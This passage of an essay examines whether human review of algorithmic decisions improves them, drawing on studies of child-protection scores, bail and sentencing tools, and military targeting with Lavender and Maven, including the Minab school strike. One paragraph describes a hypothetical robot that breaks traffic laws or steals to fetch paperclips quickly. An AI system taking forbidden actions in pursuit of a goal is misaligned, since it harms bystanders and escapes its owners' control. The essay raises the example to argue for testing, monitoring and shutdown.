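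The workers don't seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have done so if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But the workers heard what the caller said and could open the original records, which were still correct. A worker who paid attention to both could make a good decision without suspecting that the score was wrong. Their review worked as a safety margin should, protecting some children from a failure that nobody had anticipated.

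The protection was only partial, however. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, but they also rejected about a third of the correct ones. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the score measured only one kind of risk. A worker might decline to investigate a high-risk family that someone had visited recently, for example. The study shows that workers used other information, but not how many of their overrides were mistakes. If every rejection of a correct label were a mistake, the overrides would have done more harm than good unless around two in five labels were wrong.

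There are other reasons for caution. Except among the highest scores, workers showed much less sign of correcting scores that were too high. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might depend on it more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears away the skills people need to oversee it.

A randomised trial in another US county provides better evidence about outcomes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child protection teams a similar score for some families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams were free to ignore the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see it, although those teams didn't investigate more families overall or simply choose the ones with the highest scores. Their notes more often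 mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes, which suggests that the score helped them notice things it didn't measure.

The trial shows that the tool helped the workers, but the case for human review also depends on whether the workers improved on the tool. The law didn't allow the county to leave the decision to the tool, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favored the tool by assuming that children whom only the workers had chosen to investigate would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool still did better than the tool alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but their evidence for this is weaker than the trial's evidence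 that the tool helped the workers.

### Whether slow adoption protects people

Officials can also keep a safety margin by waiting to delegate decisions until a system has proved reliable in less dangerous work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many institutions already do this. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as those based on predictions of crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because testers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Regulators slow adoption further, for example by requiring approval for medical devices.

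On this view, slowness gives organisations time to find faults while the consequences are small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. In a real example, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to limit each round of road trials for safety. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

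However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because they expect such a reviewer either to approve everything without checking or to lose out to a faster but less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic shutdowns and actions that people can reverse. Their argument supports withholding a decision from a system until the system is proven, but not permanently.

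Waiting also does harm, because officials go on making mistakes that a more accurate system would avoid. The delay is justified only if it reveals or prevents something worse. That is plausible for a system that could fail everywhere at once, but much less plausible for a simple points-based tool with a long record.

Critics doubt that the delay will last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, however careful hospitals and courts may be. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that people can bring AI into their work without waiting for their institutions. But a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan still chooses the treatment,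 so the figures don't show that institutions have delegated decisions to AI.

Competition is a stronger objection in war, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their argument. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces are less restrained than companies because they fear that a rival will gain an advantage, civilians and taxpayers bear many of the consequences of failure, and secrecy stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Under a Ukrainian programme, for example, foreign companies can test weapons in combat and get feedback almost at once, while local soldiers and civilians bear the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption.

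The Department of War strategy says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

Competition can make caution riskier, since an army that waits may lose to one that doesn't. But it doesn't make an untested system more reliable, and the strategy contains no estimate of either risk. If the armed forces cut testing to save time, they will know less about how often their systems fail. They will then have a greater need for officers who can check an output against other information and have enough time to do it.

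## The view that human review hides risk

Human review can make an agency less safe by giving its officials false confidence. If the director of a welfare office trusts caseworkers to catch any faulty score, the office may buy a system on weak evidence, and legislators may ask few questions about it. If the caseworkers catch almost nothing, the system's mistakes reach the public much as they would without review, but now nobody is looking for them. Critics think this hidden risk is common, and some blame the rules meant to prevent it.

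### Rules that reassure

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials stay free to depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty systems. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can blame the official who signs, so both escape responsibility for a system that might never have been approved without a human reviewer.

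Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it a role in the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could proceed only if the public then reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some false scores without knowing about the fault. The claim about false security is plausible but harder to prove. A researcher would have to show that agencies with reviewers buy worse systems, or test them less, than similar agencies without reviewers, which a survey of policies can't do. Green's remedy doesn't depend on either claim being true everywhere, because an agency where oversight works should be able to produce evidence that it does.

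In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price trace the problem to lawmakers who require a human in the process without specifying that person's role. The paper lists nine possible roles. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity, or accept liability. The person may also be there to slow the process down, preserve a job, help users deal with the system, or serve as proof that somebody did something.

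These roles need different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs independent information, time and the authority to overrule the system. Someone who protects an applicant's dignity has to listen, and someone who is there to accept liability only has to be identifiable. If a statute tells judges only to "consider" a risk score, nobody can tell whether a judge who always follows the score has failed. Crootof and colleagues also warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, because the combination can have weaknesses of its own.

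### Approval without checking

Supervisors who look only at results will have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who approves everything unread, until a missed error turns out to be a disaster. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who approves 1,000 outputs unread will be right 990 times, and a careful one may do little better.

Experiments have documented this failure, but at widely different rates. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when they were demonstrably wrong. Participants in the used-car experiment followed about 61% of the model's wrong verdicts. The West Point cadets switched to match wrong advice only about 8% of the time.

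The gap arises partly because the cadets' figure excludes anyone who had already made the same mistake unaided. But committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also protect people from being misled by it. If so, simply having reviewers answer first could make review more effective.

### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and tended to occur when the AI alone was better than the person. When the person was better, the combination tended to outperform either one alone.

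An agency that withholds decisions from a more accurate system could easily miss such a loss. Suppose officials get 60 cases in 100 right on their own, a system gets 70, and officials who review the system's advice get 66. If the agency compares this with its old practice, it will report six fewer mistakes and call the reform a success. Unless it also measures how the system would have done alone, it will not notice that the system would have made four fewer mistakes without review.

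The average covers many kinds of task and doesn't weigh errors by the harm they do. Newer results are also mixed. The 2026 car buyers fit the pattern by doing worse than the model alone, but the child protection workers in Grimon and Mills's 2025 trial may have done better than the score they used would have done alone. The workers had an advantage that the car buyers lacked, because they knew things about the families that the score didn't measure.

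### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also check some outputs more carefully than others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants making a decision about teachers' jobs saw an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence. Few followed the prediction, and participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

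However, citizens treated the same advice differently depending on the teacher's ethnic background. When the prediction counted against a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3% followed it, compared with 8.6% for other teachers. The advice was of the same quality for both groups, so the bias came from the people reviewing it. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure would have seen roughly nine people in ten rejecting bad advice and might have concluded that review was working well.

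Civil servants did not show the same pattern. When the prediction went against a minority teacher, 5.0% of them followed it, compared with 8.3% for other teachers. The researchers tested them soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination than usual. The experiments therefore document selective adherence among citizens but leave its extent among officials unclear.

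In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition. That is sensible if the intuition and the recommendation rest on different evidence. But if both come from the same history of patrols and arrests, their agreement adds little evidence that the recommendation is right, and nobody will question an error they share.

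### Options the reviewer never sees

A human reviewer can correct only the cases the system shows them. Suppose a system searches 10,000 files and sends 100 to an analyst, who discards every false alarm among them. If 1% of the other 9,900 files also deserved attention, the system has missed 99 cases that the analyst had no chance to catch, yet the agency's records will still show excellent review.

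Selection can also narrow the question reviewers ask. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a neighbouring country hostile. A list of several hundred lawful targets encourages officers to work through it, and no single entry prompts them to ask whether so many strikes will achieve anything. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that leaders in the Iran war had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

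AI systems select targets for officers to consider, and this is well documented. People outside the armed forces mostly have to infer how much this changes commanders' final choices, because they cannot compare those choices with the ones commanders would have made from a different list.

### Human errors that nobody counts

Agencies often test software before buying it but seldom give their own staff the same test. They then compare a known error rate with an unknown one, which they may be tempted to treat as zero. A reported 2% error rate looks alarming when nobody has measured the human rate, even if the human rate is 4%.

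The Pentagon has measured the accuracy of both human analysts and AI at least once. Its data, published in 2024, showed that analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, the US targeting platform, did so about 60% of the time, according to Air Force Times. Maven's figure fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Keeping the decision with an analyst was therefore the more accurate choice for that task at that time. The software has changed since, so these figures don't show how accurate it is now, but they are an example of a fair comparison.

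Once an official signs off on a system's output, the agency may also record any resulting error as the official's own. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system's failure in this way a "moral crumple zone". Investigators who later want to know how often the system was wrong would then find its errors recorded as human mistakes.

### Fading skills and sudden delegation

People who rely on a system may lose the ability to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, provides some direct evidence from a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so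 differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

Officers and judges may lose skills in the same way, but this is a prediction. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat expect that commanders who keep deferring to AI will lose the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, which comes from practising independent judgment. Their argument is theoretical, and findings about colonoscopy are weak evidence about command. But the risk is easy to overlook, because a reviewer's weaker skills do no visible harm as long as the system works.

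The last danger arises when a government suddenly removes the reviewer. An army may spend ten years using a system only for recommendations, then let it act alone in a crisis because officers no longer have time to approve each output. The army would have no experience of how the system performs without human review.

Designers may even choose the system's settings on the assumption that a person will review its output. Suppose they make it flag anything suspicious and trust operators to discard false alarms. In 1,000 radar tracks it flags 50, of which 45 are harmless. The operators dismiss 43 of the harmless tracks, so the unit's record shows two wrongful engagements. If a commander switches the same system to automatic fire, it will shoot at all 45 harmless tracks.

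This is a prediction about what governments might do under pressure, not an observed pattern. Summers notes that some air defences already complete engagements without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. An army can test whether a system is fit for that authority before it needs to grant it. Critics of permanent withholding fear that an army might refuse to run such tests and later grant the authority in a hurry.

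### Lavender

The charge that human review is empty is most serious in military targeting, where outsiders can verify the least. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that, according to the report, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer interviewed by the magazine reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was that the target was male.

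The army disputed this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that officers used Lavender in intelligence work, but they disagree about whether it effectively selected people to kill and whether anybody seriously checked the selections.

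If the officers' account is right, about 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong, and checking each person's sex would remove only the women. Nearly every man the system had mistaken for a militant would stay on the list with an officer's formal approval. Data on how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would do a lot to settle the dispute, and the army should be able to produce it.

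### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had struck the school and that the US government had not accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

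Much of the explanation has nothing to do with AI. The school's building had once belonged to a military compound. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026), and satellite images later showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the note was in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting systems, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

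Officers could have made this mistake with a paper list. In 1999, long before such software existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located the wrong building and databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the Minab strike too. According to Semafor, a human reviewer might not have helped, because anyone with the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer who reads the same outdated record as the system adds no information. Specialists can compare old and new satellite images in detail, but it was unclear whether anybody had asked them to.

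The role of AI is harder to establish. Maven helped officers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, O'Connor reports, and 13,000 within a month. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators found a chain of failures, including old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

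Striking more targets each day could make a small fault in the data more harmful. Suppose two records in every 1,000 wrongly label a civilian building as military. A headquarters that strikes 50 targets a day would hit one such building every ten days and might find the fault after the first. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit two on the first day. Spending ten minutes checking each of those 1,000 targets would occupy seven officers around the clock, and spending two hours on each would occupy 83. Planners may have prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes isn't a measure of how long anyone spent checking the school.

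Accounts differ on what the staff thought the software was doing. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. If the Central Command account is right, staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, which is the less obvious form of automation bias.

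But three sources told CNN that warnings did exist. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform indicated that old intelligence had to be verified again, and officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared to one group of staff and the misplaced trust arose in another, but the two problems need different remedies. Training might cure misplaced trust in a system that gives no warnings, but it would do little about senior officers who knew the intelligence was old and chose to go ahead. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's automation bias from the decisions of an organisation's leaders.

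David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He may well be right, but that would establish only who was formally responsible, not whether that person had current images, enough time, or any reason to suspect a mistake.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. These changes could prevent a repeat of the error if the new checks use recent images or the notes that officers previously couldn't see, but checks that rely on the same database will miss it again. The changes could also lead staff to trust the absence of a warning even more, since they will have better grounds for assuming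 that the software has already checked the intelligence.

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians. In March, within weeks of the disaster, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a secure place in the budget.

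### Better design and the records it needs

Defenders of human review can reply that these criticisms apply to bad review. Summers accepts that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it. Summers argues that before fully integrating AI systems, allied governments should agree which judgments must remain human, and that they should use the same technology to improve oversight. Kahn and colleagues think that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce automation bias, but that it won't automatically reduce algorithm aversion, which may need a different remedy.

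The reply is convincing for some faults. An agency can connect its databases, show reviewers recent images, and ask for their own judgment before revealing the system's. The reply is less convincing for rare errors, because even a trained person finds it hard to stay alert through hundreds of correct outputs. Preserving officials' skills also has a drawback, because they must sometimes work without the system's help. And an agency has little reason to make these changes while it believes its reviewers are doing well.

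It could find out by keeping a few records:

| Record | Warning sign | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | Approvals faster than anyone could read the file | Approval without checking |
| Override rate for each reviewer | A rate near zero, or large differences on similar cases | Approval without checking, or arbitrary overrides |
| Override rate for each group of people affected | Different treatment of similar cases | Selective adherence |
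| Results with deliberately wrong outputs | Reviewers approve most of them | Review that can't catch errors |
| A random sample of cases the system did not flag | Important cases among them | Options the reviewer never sees |
| Reviewers' scores on the same test as the system | Officials err more often than the agency assumed | Uncounted human errors |
| Reviewers' scores without AI, year after year | A steady fall | Fading skills |
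| Simulations in which the system acts alone | Many more errors than with review | Unsafe sudden delegation |

Review times and override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. A reviewer who overrides 1% of outputs may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading them. Long review times are also weak evidence of careful review, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

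An agency can test reviewers more directly by planting deliberately wrong outputs among the real ones. Airport security services already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. If an agency plants 50 wrong outputs among several thousand real ones and a team catches 20, the team's detection rate is about 40%, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the rare and serious kind, or reviewers will pass by catching only obvious ones.

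The test also has to be harmless. A court could test judges on old cases instead of giving them false scores about current defendants. An army could run an exercise in which a school is still labeled as a military site and count how many officers ask for a new photograph.

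## Sentencing and bail: whether judges' departures from risk scores help

American courts offer a good test of these views because many record the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision and what the defendant did next. Judges often reject the recommendations. A judge who does so may be making a mistake, may have information the tool lacks, or may care about something other than the outcome the tool predicts. The court file might show a low risk score and an order for jail whichever explanation is right, so researchers have to compare thousands of cases to tell the explanations apart.

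### What a risk score predicts

A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to do a particular thing within a particular period, such as miss a court date before trial or commit another felony within three years. Most scores come from checklists. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes Kentucky's 2011 bail score, which had twelve questions and ran from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and lacking a verified local address for the past year added 2. Judges saw only the category, which was low risk for totals of 0 to 5, moderate risk for 6 to 13, and high risk for 14 to 24.

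At a bail hearing, the judge mostly has to predict whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime if released before trial, so a perfect forecast would settle most of the decision. It would settle only part of a sentencing decision, because the punishment also depends on how serious the offence was and how much the offender is to blame.

In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. That paper repeated the experiment and again found little difference, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases. The algorithms' lead was larger when people didn't learn after each answer whether they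 had been right. Judges also lack immediate feedback, since they may wait months to find out what a defendant did, if they ever do.

### Bail in New York and the missing outcomes

The best-known estimate of the harm from judges' discretion comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They trained a model on defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, so the main simulation counted missed court dates, which the paper includes under "crime".

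Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In the simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell. If these gains are real, leaving the decision with judges put many people in jail without reducing crime.

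But nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers can check a prediction only against a known outcome, or "label", and the judge's decision determines which cases have one. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a court handles 300 defendants, and judges notice a warning sign in some of them, such as talk of leaving the state, that never enters the records.

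| Group (100 people each) | Judges' decision | Would miss court if released | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record, no warning sign | Release | 10 | 10 |
| Short record, warning sign | Jail | 60 | 10 |
| Long record, no warning sign | Release | 20 | 20 |

Under the judges, 30 people miss court. The model's data doesn't include the warning sign and covers only released defendants, so it predicts that 10% of everyone with a short record will miss court. It therefore recommends releasing both groups with short records and jailing the people with long ones. In the simulation, missed court dates fall from 30 to 20 with the same number of people in jail, but in reality they would rise to 70. Testing the model on more released defendants wouldn't reveal the fault, because about 10% of those with short records do miss court.

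The model would be right if the "warning sign" the judges reacted to were irrelevant, such as a surly expression. The jailed group would then behave like the first group, and missed court dates would fall to 20.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 people in 100 and a strict one releases 80, researchers can have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. All of these people were released, so researchers know what they did. The model did better than the strict judges, which is good evidence that some of the gain is real. But the method can't show what would happen if people whom even lenient judges jail were released, and any plan to empty the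 jails would have to release some of them.

In a later study, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains in the simulation, but it gives no reason to think that every judge does worse than a model.

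### Which judges' overrides add accuracy

No judge received advice from the New York model. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who did receive a tool's advice. The tool produced two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation based on both. It recommended release in more than four out of five cases, often with regular check-ins. The law required judges to consider only the risk of these two kinds of misconduct, so they could not legitimately override the tool to pursue a different aim.

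A judge may override a tool simply because the judge is stricter or more lenient, which isn't a measure of skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does will match it, however strict the judge is, so a judge who does worse must be choosing the wrong people to release.

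On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the tool, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges had much the same politics and years of experience as the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the tool about as often and in similar cases, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a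 serious violent crime while out on bail. This could reflect poor statistical reasoning or fear of ending up in the news over a similar case.

These results support the view that most overrides at bail are errors, but they depend on how the researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released. Without any assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The researchers narrowed this range by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants with similar scores, they measured how misconduct rose with judges' release rates, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Several other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

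A court that believed the 90% figure could measure whether each judge's overrides correct more errors than they add, the test any human review has to pass, and limit only the overrides of judges who fail it. Making the tool's advice binding on every judge would lose the contribution of those who improve on it. Judges would probably resent being ranked, and those with few cases would be hard to rank reliably.

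### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can avoid some of this reconstruction. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. In about 1,900 cases, the researchers randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. Giving the judge the assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

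Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the trial to compare accuracy in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They could do so without knowing how people who faced cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it. In a hypothetical version with 1,000 defendants in each group, the results might look like this:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
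|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, misbehaved | 120 | 125 |
| Of these, behaved | 580 | 595 |

With the score, the judge wrongly released five more people. Because defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. If 15 more of them went free in the group with the score, then 15 fewer must have faced cash bail needlessly. The judge therefore made ten fewer errors overall with the score, and this calculation doesn't require guessing what any particular defendant would have done.

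In the real trial, the score did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the tool alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, and would have imposed needless cash bail more often on non-white than on white defendants. These estimates are less secure than the first result, because following the tool would have meant releasing some people on whom the judge imposed bail, and how they would have behaved without bail is again unknown.

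The Wisconsin result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool outperformed nine in ten judges. The studies covered different places and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues set the tool's release rate to match each judge's, which tests how well the tool ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Wisconsin tool's recommendations without adjusting them. A tool that ranks people well but recommends bail too readily would do well on the first test and badly on the second. A court with such a tool could keep it and change the cutoff.

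### Young offenders in Virginia

At sentencing, a judge who departs from a risk score may accept the forecast but disagree with the recommended punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. Lawmakers wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. If a defendant's score was low enough, a box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore the box without giving a reason, because the ordinary sentence was still within the state's guidelines.

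Judges followed the score's recommendation in only 44% of cases. The score still had an effect. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges apparently became harsher towards people without a recommendation, and the overall use of jail and prison stayed the same.

Virginia could still have reduced reoffending by locking up the same number of people but choosing those most likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In their main estimate, the share of offenders convicted of another felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. One judge, whom the paper quotes from earlier research, compared using the scores to going to psychics, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

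Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous stays in prison or jail added only 9. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

This can cancel the benefit of a good forecast. Suppose a court has 100 offenders and 40 prison places. Forty offenders are young, with a 30% chance of committing another crime if they stay free, and 60 are older, with a 10% chance. If the judge ignores age, about 16 young and 24 older offenders go to prison, which prevents 16 × 0.3 + 24 × 0.1 = 7.2 crimes. Filling all 40 places with young offenders would prevent 40 × 0.3 = 12. The whole gain comes from imprisoning more young people, so a judge who refuses to do that will get none of it, however accurate the score is.

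The refusal may be reasonable. A 20-year-old is more likely than a 45-year-old to steal again, but many people also think the 20-year-old is less to blame, being more impulsive and more easily led. Youth therefore strengthens the case for prison as a way to prevent crime but weakens the case for it as deserved punishment. A judge who gives a young defendant a shorter sentence may fully agree with the forecast. American law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and every state has a separate justice system for children.

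Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail after Virginia adopted the score, and their sentences grew by about 12%. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Young defendants' relative chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points, and their relative sentence length by 45% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from most of the tool's effect. But some of those whom judges spared will have committed crimes that a prison term would have prevented.

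Leniency towards the young can't justify all the departures. Judges also locked up more than half of the people for whom the tool recommended an alternative, and most of those people were not young. In the final version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration. Some of the older, low-risk defendants in Virginia's jails may have been there because judges distrusted the tool, or because their county had no treatment programme.

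Mercy is a legitimate aim of sentencing, but judges did not extend it fairly across races when they departed from the scores. Among defendants without a recommendation for leniency, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare black defendants than white ones with similar scores and recommended sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges knew more than the tool about the risk of reoffending. They built a second risk score with more detail from criminal records and found that it didn't predict which recommendations judges rejected. This is evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the tool with facts from the file. The test doesn't show whether judges learned something useful in the courtroom, because the second score couldn't include that information either.

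They suggest that earlier research on bail may also have mistaken leniency towards the young for bad prediction. This is possible in New York, but less likely in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues found similar results for defendants of different ages. Even if judges there were deliberately lenient towards the young, the law allowed this only where age affected the risk of misconduct.

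### Scores as cover for a lenient decision

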